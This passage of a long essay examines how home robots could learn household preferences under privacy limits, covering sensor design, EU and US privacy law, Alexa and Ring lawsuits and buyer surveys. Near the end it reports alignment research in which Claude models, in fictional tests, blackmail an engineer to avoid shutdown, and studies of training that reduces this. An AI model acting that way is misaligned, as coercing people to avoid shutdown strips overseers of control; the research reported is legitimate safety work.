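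The robot therefore has to know roughly how long people have been using the room. For things people do on purpose, a wrong guess can mislead it in the other direction. In one simulated test, a robot found two apples in a basket and correctly inferred that it should pick more. If it had assumed that the resident had been there much longer, it would have concluded from the two apples that the resident didn't much want them.

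*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the 2019 method's hand-written scene descriptions with learned ones and reproduced a specific skill in simulated robots from a single state. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) made the calculation much faster and removed the need for a fixed guess about how long the person had been acting. These papers improved the mathematics, but a simulated robot's pose is much simpler than a kitchen.

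Observing a home once has an advantage over filming it for weeks, because people who behave differently on camera can't change what they did before the camera arrived. They can still tidy up, though, as the Roomba testers had to.

A picture of a room exposes a lot even when nobody is in it. Glasses kept on the top shelf may point to a toddler, just as postponed vacuuming may point to a night worker, and a real room contains hundreds of such clues. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested seven leading models of the time and found that they could infer personal facts from pictures that didn't show the person, such as an ordinary view of their living room. The facts it considers include age, income, sex and location. A robot could reduce the risk by turning the picture into a list of objects and deleting the picture, but an insulin pen on that list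 would still suggest that someone in the home has diabetes.

### Coarser sensors

People consider some sensors much more private than others. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, surveyed 62 people, 77% of whom said that ordinary colour images could violate privacy. They were more likely to consider depth images, which record only distances, private. They preferred a camera that never captures detail to software that blurs it afterwards, as 1X promises to do with faces. Most accepted pictures of 32 × 32 pixels and preferred 16 × 16. Participants in a second survey of 149 people wanted lower resolution as the robot came closer to a face, passport, credit card or private chat. Both groups were young, with an average age of about 27, and judged still pictures online.

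A 16 × 16 image has 576 times fewer pixels than a 384 × 384 one. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (2025) used an AI model to look for private information in 130 images containing a face, bank card, passport or private chat. At 16 × 16, the model found no readable private information, but it still reported that 52% of the images contained something private, because it could recognise shapes such as the outline of a card. The test covered only single images, and a moving robot takes many, which together may show more than any one of them.

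The loss of detail makes furniture harder to recognise. Existing software for labelling the objects in a room almost stopped working at 16 × 16 pixels, but a network trained for blurry pictures recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB* (2026) added sharp depth images to the blurry colour ones and tested the resulting map in a real indoor space. The system found both tables in the space but also detected two that weren't there.

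Robots that pick things up have more trouble. *StereoPolicy* (2026), which compares several kinds of input on a tool-hanging task, notes that glass and other transparent objects often leave gaps in depth data, which is a problem in a kitchen. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, found in simulation that adding complete depth data to colour raised success by about ten points, but gaps covering a sixth of the wrist camera's image removed the benefit. These experiments mostly test depth as an addition to colour, so they give little reason to expect that a robot could load a dishwasher without a colour camera.

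A robot can also use detailed sensors but share only part of what they record. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, tested this in 120 simulated scenes. Their robot did not share its pictures and sent other software only the information each task required. An attacker then tried to learn about the home from that information.

| What the robot gives up | Task | Score with more detail | Score with less detail | What remains exposed |
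|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour detail, from 384 × 384 to 16 × 16 pixels | Labelling objects in a room (overlap with the correct labels) | 0.42 | 0.31 | Rough shapes |
| Colour pictures, replaced by 3D points | Hanging up a tool | 90% | 76% | The shapes of objects and rooms |
| The name of the object it must reach, replaced by an area | Reaching the object | 99.5% | 99.5% | Almost nothing about the type of object |
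| Exact shapes of obstacles | Predicting collisions (F1) | 1.00 | 0.95 | The type of object, with an F1 score of 0.56 instead of 0.70 |
| Distances on the map | Finding a route | 100% | 100% | Often enough to recognise the home |

The second row overstates how much removing colour hurts performance, because the two robots also used different learning methods. In the last row, Xu and Ayday compared three kinds of map that guided the robot equally well. The attacker could match a slightly altered map to the right home in 53% to 97% of cases, depending on the kind of map. A map showing only which areas connect was easier to match than one that kept the layout but removed its true scale, but the order was reversed in a second set of 120 simulated houses. A designer therefore can't assume that a less detailed map is more private, and has to test it by attacking it.

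Software can also hide chosen objects in the robot's video. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) reports that this worked on moving robots and a drone without reducing their performance. However, the software has to recognise an object, such as a passport, before hiding it, so it protects people from whoever receives the video but not from the device itself.

How much a robot needs a microphone depends on what the robot is for. Tau's robots clean with their microphones switched off, but the robot in *PARAssist* would lose the conversations it uses to interpret vague requests. A button that lets residents speak to the robot when they choose would preserve most of the commands and corrections.

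### Volunteers, staged homes and simulation

A company can collect training data from paid volunteers instead of customers. The volunteers can demonstrate chores in their own homes or in a staged apartment, and a robot that learns to grip a mug there can probably grip one elsewhere. Volunteers may differ from people who refuse cameras, but this matters less for teaching physical skills than for teaching values. A staged apartment also has no residents, so the robot can't learn from their reactions that it shouldn't throw out something like a child's drawing.

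Simulation also removes the need for volunteers. *RoboTidy* offers photorealistic simulated homes where robots can practise moving around and putting things away. It builds them with Gaussian splatting, a technique that usually reconstructs a scene from photographs, so a simulated home may still show somebody's real one.

A simulation contains only the preferences its designers put there. Collin and Ayub created 30 users by telling a language model to act out ten characters, such as one who likes visible clutter and one who can't reach high shelves. They warn that the results aren't validated data on human preferences. A robot trained this way may learn to adapt quickly to different people, but checking whether it has adapted correctly requires testing it with real people.

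### Learning what a household considers private

A robot could also learn which observations its household objects to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, propose treating privacy as one of the preferences in an assistance game. The robot looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ · ( R_task(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · C_privacy(sₜ, Iₜ, aₜ) ) ]

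At each moment t, R_task is the benefit of action a in situation s, C_privacy is the privacy cost, and λ is how heavily this person weighs privacy against usefulness. The discount factor γ gives later moments less weight. I, the unusual term, is what the robot has inferred about the person. The robot can incur a privacy cost by inferring that someone has diabetes, even if it tells nobody.

Suppose that reminding a resident aloud to take insulin has a benefit of 10, and a privacy cost of 2 when the resident is alone and 20 when guests are present. The robot subtracts the privacy cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from the benefit and speaks if the result is positive. With λ = 1, the net benefit is 8 when the resident is alone and −10 with guests, so the robot speaks only when there are no guests. With λ = 0.4, the net benefits are 9.2 and 2, so it also speaks in front of guests.

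The robot would learn λ and the privacy cost from instructions ("never look at the documents on my desk"), complaints after a mistake, and hints such as a lowered voice or a hand over a letter. The paper reports no experiments. It lists several unsolved problems, including what to do when a guest arrives, how to interpret unclear hints, and whose wishes count when a parent and a teenager disagree.

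The proposal is also partly circular. The robot has to be listening to notice a lowered voice, and the lowered voice tells it which conversation is sensitive. People complain only after it has intruded. Even the formula requires the robot to make an inference before it can work out whether making it was acceptable.

Serramia and colleagues avoid observing the home by predicting a user's privacy choices from those of similar users. They used a survey in which 1,737 people rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a smart assistant to share particular data in particular situations. For each person in the test, the method compared their known answers, 71 on average, with other people's. It picked everyone whose answers matched exactly, or at least the five closest people, and averaged their ratings of the situation in question.

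The predictions were off by 0.60 points on average, compared with 1.04 for the whole population's average rating and 1.61 for random guessing. For the 100 people whose own answers varied most, the error rose to 0.75, still well below the 1.29 from the population average. One weakness is that the method adds up the differences between two people instead of averaging them, so someone who answered only six of the same questions can look more similar than someone who answered sixty.

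The researchers then asked 47 new people, who had each answered 32 questions, to judge rules the method had predicted for them. The participants rated these rules as more appropriate than random ones, but the predictions closed only 24% of the gap between the random rules' rating and a perfect rating. The method also needs a central collection of many people's preferences about what to hide. Morel and colleagues, who reviewed 39 AI privacy assistants, classify it as running remotely. They also warn that assistants trained on past choices can keep reinforcing those choices, and they rated most of the user studies they found as low or very low quality.

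The circularity is less serious if the robot learns about categories instead of secrets. A resident can say "don't keep anything about health" without mentioning a diagnosis, or mark a room as off limits without saying what is in it. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models for Generating Fine-Grained Visual Privacy* (2025) gave a model a picture and one of three broad labels for the user, such as "privacy pragmatist", and had it draft detailed rules. The label reveals very little about the user, but it can't describe somebody who is relaxed about the kitchen and strict about letters. The model also has to see the scene before writing rules for it.

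Cautious defaults avoid the problem at the start by treating everything as private until someone tells the robot otherwise. Suppose that 90% of households don't mind a robot entering the bedroom, that a question causes one unit of annoyance, and that an unwanted visit causes 20. A robot that enters without asking causes an average of 2 units per household, while one that asks first causes 1. If 10% of households object, asking is better whenever an unwanted visit is more than ten times as bad as a question. The method by Serramia and colleagues could reduce the number of questions, because it makes no rule when its prediction is unclear, and the device could ask only in those cases.

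A cautious default also relies on owners to loosen it. Very few Echo owners found the setting that kept their recordings at home, and a setting that lets a robot into the bedroom could be just as easy to miss. If they missed it, the robot would protect their privacy but leave their bedrooms uncleaned, which would give the manufacturer a commercial reason to choose the opposite default.

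## What does the law allow a company to learn from life at home?

Privacy law limits what a manufacturer can collect and keep, even though the manufacturer may have a commercial reason to let its robot observe more than residents would choose. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for using anyone's personal data. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the limits there depend on the state, on whether the company misled anyone, and on whether the data come from a child, a voice or a face.

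### Why open-ended learning fits European law badly

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Under its purpose limitation rule, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with them. The data minimisation rule limits the company to the data necessary for those purposes.

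The two rules work well together when the purpose is narrow. A company whose robot has to decide when to vacuum can justify keeping a log of postponements, but not weeks of living-room video. If the purpose is to learn what the household wants, almost any observation might be relevant, so minimisation would exclude very little.

Regulators reject vague purposes for collecting personal data. In 2013, the EU's data protection authorities jointly listed "improving users' experience" as a purpose that is usually too vague. In 2024, in the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems's case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a social network can't use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. A robot maker that kept all its data in case some of it later revealed a user's preference would probably have the same problem.

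Value learning starts from the idea that designers don't know in advance what matters to people, but the GDPR expects them to state in advance what they want to find out. Designers can avoid this conflict by dividing the task into narrower ones. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to some earlier examples.

| What the company wants to learn | Data it could justify | Main legal difficulty |
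|---|---|---|
| When to vacuum | Postponements and their times | Little, if it deletes old entries |
| Where a family keeps its things | Lists of objects on each shelf | Some objects reveal an illness or a religion |
| When to remind someone to take insulin | The person's medicine schedule | Health data, which usually needs explicit consent |
| How to grip a mug in any home | Recordings from many homes | Serving this household doesn't require it |
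| What the household values | No clear limit | The purpose is too vague |

A robot could also ask permission for new purposes as they arise. If it can't tell whose mug is whose, it could ask the family whether it may learn that. This resembles the assistance game, but frequent requests would encourage careless answers.

### Sensitive facts and the household exemption

The GDPR prohibits companies from using data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions, sex life or certain other sensitive facts, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly. In 2022, it ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner can fall under this rule, because the name indirectly reveals the person's sexual orientation. In 2024, it ruled that an online pharmacy order for non-prescription medicine is health data, even if it is only likely,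 not certain, that the medicine is for the customer.

On this reading, a preference model could count as health data without containing a diagnosis. An order for medicine is much stronger evidence of an illness than a taste for low-sodium food, so it is uncertain how far courts would extend the rule. If they extended it to every preference that correlates with an illness, almost every detailed preference model would count as health data.

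The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do as a "purely personal or household activity", so a resident who films a birthday party doesn't need a legal basis. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The exemption also doesn't cover companies that supply the means of recording. A manufacturer that receives a home robot's footage of a dinner guest therefore has many duties to that guest under the GDPR, even though the robot's owner may have few.

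Another EU law, the Data Act, has applied since September 2025 and gives people a right to the data their connected products generate, including the right to have it sent to another company. Products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must give users direct access to the data where feasible. However, the act's introductory text excludes information a company infers from the data. A family could take its log of postponed vacuuming to a rival manufacturer, but not the preference model built from it. Family members could still ask to see the model, because the GDPR's right of access covers inferences about identifiable people.

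### Europe's unfinished rule on AI training

The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that people's own interests and rights don't override. Many AI developers rely on this provision, but lawyers disagree about whether they can. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed settling the matter in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would also amend the Data Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

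Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the EU's member states opposed a proposal to let companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that included it. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would allow this use, but people could object to it. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete them or, if that was impossible, keep them out of the AI's outputs.

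None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states must first negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that the change would let companies use practically any data they hold, including data from people who were never their customers. It says the text assumes that a company's interest outweighs people's rights. KIberblick reads the text as still requiring companies to weigh the two. If KIberblick is right, a company's claim to use video from people's bedrooms would remain weak.

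Even on noyb's reading, the change would help home robots less than chatbots. The exception for sensitive data might cover footage that happens to show a pill bottle, but not data a robot collects to learn when someone takes their pills. A separate EU rule, which the member states want to keep, requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless this is necessary for a service the user asked for. The EU's data protection board says in its guidelines that this rule applies to voice assistants, and that profiling users, for example, requires consent. A manufacturer would therefore probably still need consent to upload a robot's recordings for training.

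The member states also want to relax the rules for records in which names have been replaced. KIberblick explains that, under their proposal, these records would not count as personal data for a company that can't identify the people in them. Faces would make most home footage identifiable. It is less clear whether a list of preferences would be, because even if the answers fit only one household, a company that buys the list can tell whose it is only by matching the answers to something else it knows.

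### Children's data and deleted models in the United States

The strictest federal rules protect children under 13. The FTC revised them in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company may not keep a child's data indefinitely. It must publish a retention policy that states why it needs the data and when it will delete them. Voiceprints and face templates now count as personal information. A company can record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately afterwards.

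The FTC said that giving children's data to another company to train AI is not an integral part of a service, so it needs separate consent from a parent. This doesn't stop a company from training its own models on data it collected with a parent's general consent. The rules apply only to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting a child's data. Whether the maker of a general household robot counts as knowing this may depend on whether it lets parents create profiles for their children.

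The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built with data from children who used its diet app. The case closest to home robots came in 2023, when the FTC accused Amazon's camera company, Ring, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of training algorithms on the videos without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

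All three companies settled, so these cases don't show how a court would rule if a company fought such an order. The FTC did not announce a similar requirement in the Alexa case, which it settled on the same day as Ring's. But the threat of such an order could matter more to a robot maker than a fine. If recordings from even 1% of homes were unlawful, the company might have to retrain its model on the other 99%, because it usually can't remove what the model learned from particular recordings. The EU's data protection board said in a December 2024 opinion that European regulators can also order a company to delete a model.

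### The Alexa voiceprint case

Illinois has an unusually strong biometric privacy law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. Before a company collects a voiceprint or face scan, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting the data, why, and how long it will keep them, and get written permission. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one (Levine, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*).

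In 2019, people in Illinois sued Amazon, alleging that Alexa had recorded users and non-users, including children, without permission. The case now concerns the voiceprints behind Voice ID, which users set up by reading phrases aloud in the Alexa app. Amazon denies breaking the law and argued that people gave informed consent during setup. In 2023, a judge called this a "close call" but let the case continue, according to Morris, Manning & Martin's *Amazon Alexa Users’ BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss* (2023).

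In November 2025, the judge allowed two of the plaintiffs to represent everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014, a group of about 1.2 million people (Varona, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Users Win Cert. Of 1.2M-Member BIPA Class*). The ruling only lets them sue together, and no court has found that Amazon broke the law.

If Amazon lost and owed each member $1,000, it would pay $1.2 billion. It could once have owed far more, because the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that each scan could count as a separate violation. Someone who spoke to Alexa 20 times a day could have claimed for 7,300 violations in a year, or $7.3 million. Illinois changed the law in 2024 to allow one award per person. A federal appeals court has since applied this change to older cases, which lawyers expect to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*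 (2026).

The two sides failed to reach a settlement in February 2026. They were due to meet a mediator again on 29 October and report to the court by 5 November. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement since then.

The case may not help bystanders much, although the original complaint included them. A guest who never read the phrases in the app probably has no voiceprint with Amazon and so isn't part of the group, even if Alexa recorded everything the guest said.

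### The Ring suit over visitors' faces

The newer suit is about visitors. In December 2025, Ring introduced Familiar Faces, which lets a camera announce "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". To do this, it has to scan everyone who comes into view, including people it doesn't recognise. Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident who had visited friends and relatives with Ring cameras, sued Amazon and Ring on 1 June 2026. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face the feature has scanned.

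The complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026) alleges that Ring collected visitors' face data without their consent and stored it in Amazon's cloud. Ring says it keeps unrecognised faces for 30 days and recognised ones for 180. The complaint disputes this, alleging that a customer can cancel a subscription, return later and find the saved profiles still working. That would show that Ring keeps some profiles longer than it says, but not that it keeps strangers' faces longer.

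According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, Amazon responded that the feature is off until the owner turns it on, the face data are encrypted, and the app tells owners to get visitors' explicit consent where the law requires it. This makes the owner responsible for telling couriers about face recognition before they reach the door. No court appears to have ruled on Sigwalt's allegations.

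According to the complaint, Ring doesn't offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, because of their laws. Sigwalt's lawyers treat this as evidence that Ring could protect everyone. It also shows how much legal protection depends on the state. Sigwalt is relying on Virginia's consumer protection and computer crime laws and on older rules about intrusion, none of which dealt specifically with face recognition.

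### One buyer, several people recorded

Under the GDPR, the owner of a smart speaker can't consent on behalf of a partner or a guest. Consent must also be freely given, which is hardly possible for a live-in nanny who could lose both job and home by refusing. A company that relies on legitimate interest instead of consent must still inform the people it records.

US wiretap laws restrict the secret recording of conversations. Federal law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees to it. Suppose the owner of a listening robot has two friends to dinner. While the owner is talking with them, the owner's consent is enough. If the owner goes to the kitchen and the friends keep talking, nobody in the conversation has agreed to the recording. In California and several other states, everyone in a confidential conversation has to consent, so the recording could also be illegal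 while the owner is at the table.

These laws are less useful against cameras. Federal appeals courts have ruled that the federal wiretap law doesn't cover silent video, so a robot with its microphones off, like Tau's, largely avoids liability under it. In a 2024 case about eufy home cameras, a judge dismissed the federal wiretap claim but let some claims about face recognition and misleading privacy promises proceed, according to Inside Class Actions' *Illinois Federal Court Partially Dismisses Wiretapping, BIPA Claims Involving Home Security Products* (2024).

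Bystanders may also lose legal protection if a company can't identify them. In an earlier suit by people who weren't Ring customers, Amazon argued that the Illinois law didn't apply because the company had "no way of identifying these unknown individuals". MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells* reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case at that stage. If Amazon's argument succeeded, a company could owe more protection to a named customer than to a stranger who never consented.

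### What Amazon's new terms change

On 14 August 2026, Amazon changed its conditions of use for US customers. They must now take almost any dispute to arbitration, a private process without a judge or jury, and can't join a class action. According to TechSpot's *Amazon makes it harder for customers to sue* (2026), the terms took effect on the day Amazon emailed customers, and anyone who keeps using an Amazon service accepts them. Customers can still go to a small claims court.

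The Alexa and Ring suits can continue because they predate the change, but later cases will be harder to bring. Apple offered up to $20 per device in the Siri settlement, and hardly anyone would go through arbitration alone for that amount, though someone with an Illinois claim worth $1,000 might.

About 75,000 Amazon customers filed individual arbitration claims alleging that Alexa had recorded them without consent. Amazon faced millions of dollars in fees and dropped its arbitration rule in 2021. Its new terms make mass filing less effective by grouping similar claims into batches if 25 or more arrive within six months.

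A guest doesn't accept Amazon's terms by walking into someone's home. But many guests have their own Amazon accounts, and the terms cover almost any dispute connected with an Amazon service. Amazon could argue that a visitor who bought a book from it last week must arbitrate a complaint about a friend's doorbell. A court would have to decide whether the agreement covers that complaint. The terms don't stop the FTC or a state from suing.

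### When police can get home recordings

In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a home or make a company hand over stored recordings. In a 2001 case about a heat-sensing camera pointed at a house, the Supreme Court wrote that in the home "all details are intimate details." But the constitutional protection restricts the government, not a company that already has the data.

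Police can get recordings without a warrant if the owner agrees to share them, and a guest in the footage usually can't prevent this. A company may also volunteer recordings if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In July 2022, Amazon told a US senator that Ring had done this 11 times that year. It is less clear how courts would treat a preference model. It isn't a recording or a message, but police could use it to learn when a home is usually empty or whether a resident works nights.

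In the EU, national laws determine most police access. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, which was due to apply from 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state can order a company in another to produce stored data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. An order for the contents of recordings needs approval from a judge or court and generally must concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

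### Is the law too weak or too strict?

Critics who find the law too weak say its main remedies come too late. People can object to AI training only if they know about it, and ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that the right to object becomes "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from the data. Calo objects more broadly that American privacy law concentrates on flows of information, measurable harm, and notice and consent. A robot that makes people feel watched in their own bedroom may cause no harm that such a law recognises.

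Companies complain mostly about uncertainty. In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), written while the member states still opposed an article on AI training, industry groups warned that businesses would lack a clear legal basis and that countries would interpret the rules differently. For a small robotics company, the cost of finding out what the law means in 27 countries could matter more than the restrictions. The letter is weaker evidence about home robots because it concerns AI development in general.

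There is better evidence that strict laws block particular features. People in Illinois can't use Familiar Faces, even if they are willing to get their relatives' written consent. Similar limits would make it harder for a robot to tell household members' preferences apart. But in much of the United States, a company can keep a detailed log of when a household sleeps, eats and has visitors, as long as it describes this honestly. Some states are stricter. Since October 2025, Maryland has required companies to collect only what is reasonably necessary for the product or service a customer asked for.

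Manufacturers can avoid some of these restrictions by keeping data on the device. In 2022, an Illinois appeals court rejected claims about Apple's face and fingerprint recognition because customers' biometric data stayed on their own devices, under their control. A company whose robot recognised residents without uploading face or voice data could make the same argument, but it could not then use those data to improve its other robots.

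## Do privacy limits rule out teaching machines values through household products?

Limits on recording in homes hinder teaching machines values only to the extent that machines would have learned values from the recordings. So far, companies have mostly used such recordings to improve speech recognition and to train machines to detect obstacles and copy an operator's movements.

A manufacturer has four broad strategies to choose from. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

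| Strategy | Exposure | Coverage of people | Speed of learning | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record all customers' homes | Very high, including guests and workers | Wide among owners, but misses what they hide and everyone who won't buy | Fast for physical skills, uncertain for values | The manufacturer |
| Record paid or opt-in homes | High, but in far fewer homes | Narrow, because people who refuse may want different things | Fast for physical skills, uncertain for values | The manufacturer |
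| Learn locally from a shared starting model | Moderate, because a detailed preference model stays in the home | Every owner, though the starting model may lack rare preferences | Slow at first, then good for one household | The household, within limits the manufacturer sets |
| Learn only from questions and corrections | Low | Anyone willing to answer, including people who refuse cameras | Fast for wishes people can state, slow for habits, useless for gripping a mug | Whoever answers the questions |

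Recording everyone has a smaller advantage over recording volunteers than the table suggests, because the owners it adds are those who would have refused, and they are the most likely to unplug the device or handle private matters elsewhere. Learning locally gives the household less control than it appears to, since the manufacturer can change the starting model with a software update.

A company can also combine strategies. It could pay volunteers for recordings of people loading dishwashers, and learn from its customers only through questions and corrections. Privacy would then rule out teaching values only if a company had to record homes to learn something important about values.

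### The case that privacy is a binding limit

A robot's values matter most in situations that families are least willing to record. Suppose someone is dying at home in one of every 200 households in any year. A company that records 10,000 volunteer households would expect 50 such cases. If nine in ten of these families switch the recording off, five remain, and those five are probably unusual. Recording a million customers' homes would leave about 500 cases, but it would also mean filming 995,000 homes where no one was dying. Adding noise to protect privacy would make such rare cases even harder to learn from.

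The company could instead interview 500 families some months later about what they had wanted from a machine in the house. The families could describe things no camera would show, such as which visitors they were relieved to see leave. But people remember selectively, and they would leave out whatever they found too painful or too ordinary to mention.

Two commercial arguments also support the view that privacy is a binding limit. One is that a single scandal could destroy buyers' trust and leave companies with too few homes to learn from. The other is that companies gain from holding data, so they won't adopt less intrusive strategies even where these work. The first argument weakens the second, because if scandals greatly reduced sales, companies would have a good reason to collect less.

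### Do privacy concerns stop people from buying?

In the European Union, few people who avoid connected devices give privacy as the reason. According to Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals*, 41% of people who had never used any such device in 2024 said they didn't need one, while 9% mentioned cost, 8% privacy and 7% security. Euronews (2025) reports from the same statistics that 70.9% of people used a connected device that year, so the 8% is roughly 2% of the population.

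That figure is of little use for judging attitudes to smart speakers, however. About 58% of people used an internet-connected television, while only 16% used an assistant in a smart speaker. Someone who uses the television but refuses the speaker because it listens has used a connected device, so they aren't among the people who gave these reasons. Some people who answered "I don't need it" may also have a privacy concern, since a person who expects to mute a speaker most of the time will find it less useful.

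Spain's statistics institute, INE, found much more concern. Among internet users, 34.3% cited lack of need as a reason for not using devices, 22.6% cited privacy, 21.9% security and 15.8% cost. If these are shares of all internet users, of whom 54.6% used none of the devices, about two in five non-users cited privacy. The high share of non-users suggests that INE asked about a shorter list of devices than Eurostat did, so Spaniards may not be unusually worried.

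In German surveys, support for smart homes depends heavily on how the question is worded. Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen's *Chart of the week, 2025-KW30* (2025) reports that only 12% of 2,000 adults surveyed that year would like to live in a smart home. The foundation names data protection as the main reason for reluctance, but notes that many Germans already use voice assistants or smart thermostats without thinking of them as part of a smart home. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, found that 32% would like to live in a house controlled entirely by AI.

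Bitkom also asked 597 people who use smart-home products what matters when choosing one. Data security and privacy mattered to 87%, more than price (76%) but less than ease of use (93%). This is weak evidence of what people would pay for privacy, because respondents could call everything important, and each item on the list mattered to at least 70% of them. The question also left out people who don't use smart-home products. According to Bitkom's *Smart Home* (2026), the share of Germans using such products rose from 43% in 2022 to 52% in 2026, and 48% could imagine having a humanoid robot at home.

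Purchases suggest that the scandals did limited damage. In June 2019, between the reports about Amazon's listeners and those about Apple's, a quarter of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had a smart speaker. By February 2026 the share was about a third, according to Pew's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026). Amazon said that customers had bought more than 100 million devices with Alexa by the start of 2019 and more than 500 million by May 2023. Those totals include devices made by other companies and devices that people have since thrown away.

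One scandal does not seem enough to end the speaker business, though ownership might have grown faster without the scandals, and nobody can directly observe whether it would have. One scandal could still be enough to end the business for robots, which cost far more and carry cameras into bedrooms. Even if scandals deterred only some buyers, those people would be left out of whatever the company learns.

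### Teaching common values from text

Privacy may not be a binding limit, mainly because a company can teach common values without customers' recordings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

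A different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The AI is never tempted in these conversations, so the training hardly resembles the test, yet this model also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

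Language models wrote all this material, so Anthropic didn't have to film anyone. If the results carry over to robots, they would help most with the rare situations that cameras miss. A robot that has learned why people keep letters private might leave a diary alone, even if nobody has shown it one. Nobody has tested this on a home robot, though. Kutasov and colleagues tested a chatbot that reads email and uses software tools, and they warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

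There are good reasons to be cautious about how far such training carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment that trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 invented documents about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both copies then went through the company's usual training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first copy gave better answers on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations and computer tasks, the two copies showed no consistent difference, and the second copy did better on a benchmark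 of concern for human well-being.

Anthropic and OpenAI both taught reasons, and OpenAI's documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so a lack of reasons doesn't explain why OpenAI failed where Anthropic succeeded. The companies used different models, documents and tests. OpenAI also left out its normal safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic combined documents with carefully written conversations and found that the benefits of the two added up and survived further training.

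Poor generalisation also isn't a reason to prefer home recordings. A model that copies Tau's operators learns good manners from cleaning visits, which are a very narrow context. Nobody has shown that it would behave better than a model trained on text in a very different situation, such as caring for someone who is dying.

Companies can also use text to teach respect for privacy. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models without human help and improved their scores on three public benchmarks that measure privacy violations, while keeping the models as capable as before. These benchmarks consist of written scenarios, whereas a robot in a hallway has to notice that a conversation is private before it can apply what it learned.

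Training on text leaves the manufacturer in control of the values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical final training but different documents about how they should behave, and the models learned different values. An owner would soon notice a robot that vacuums at the wrong time, but may never find out that its maker's documents favour parents over teenagers when the two disagree. But if the company publishes such a document, outsiders can read and criticise it, which is much harder to do with a million hours of footage.

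Text can't supply individual detail or physical skill, but residents can explain much of the first and paid volunteers can demonstrate the second.

### Are preferences the wrong thing to learn?

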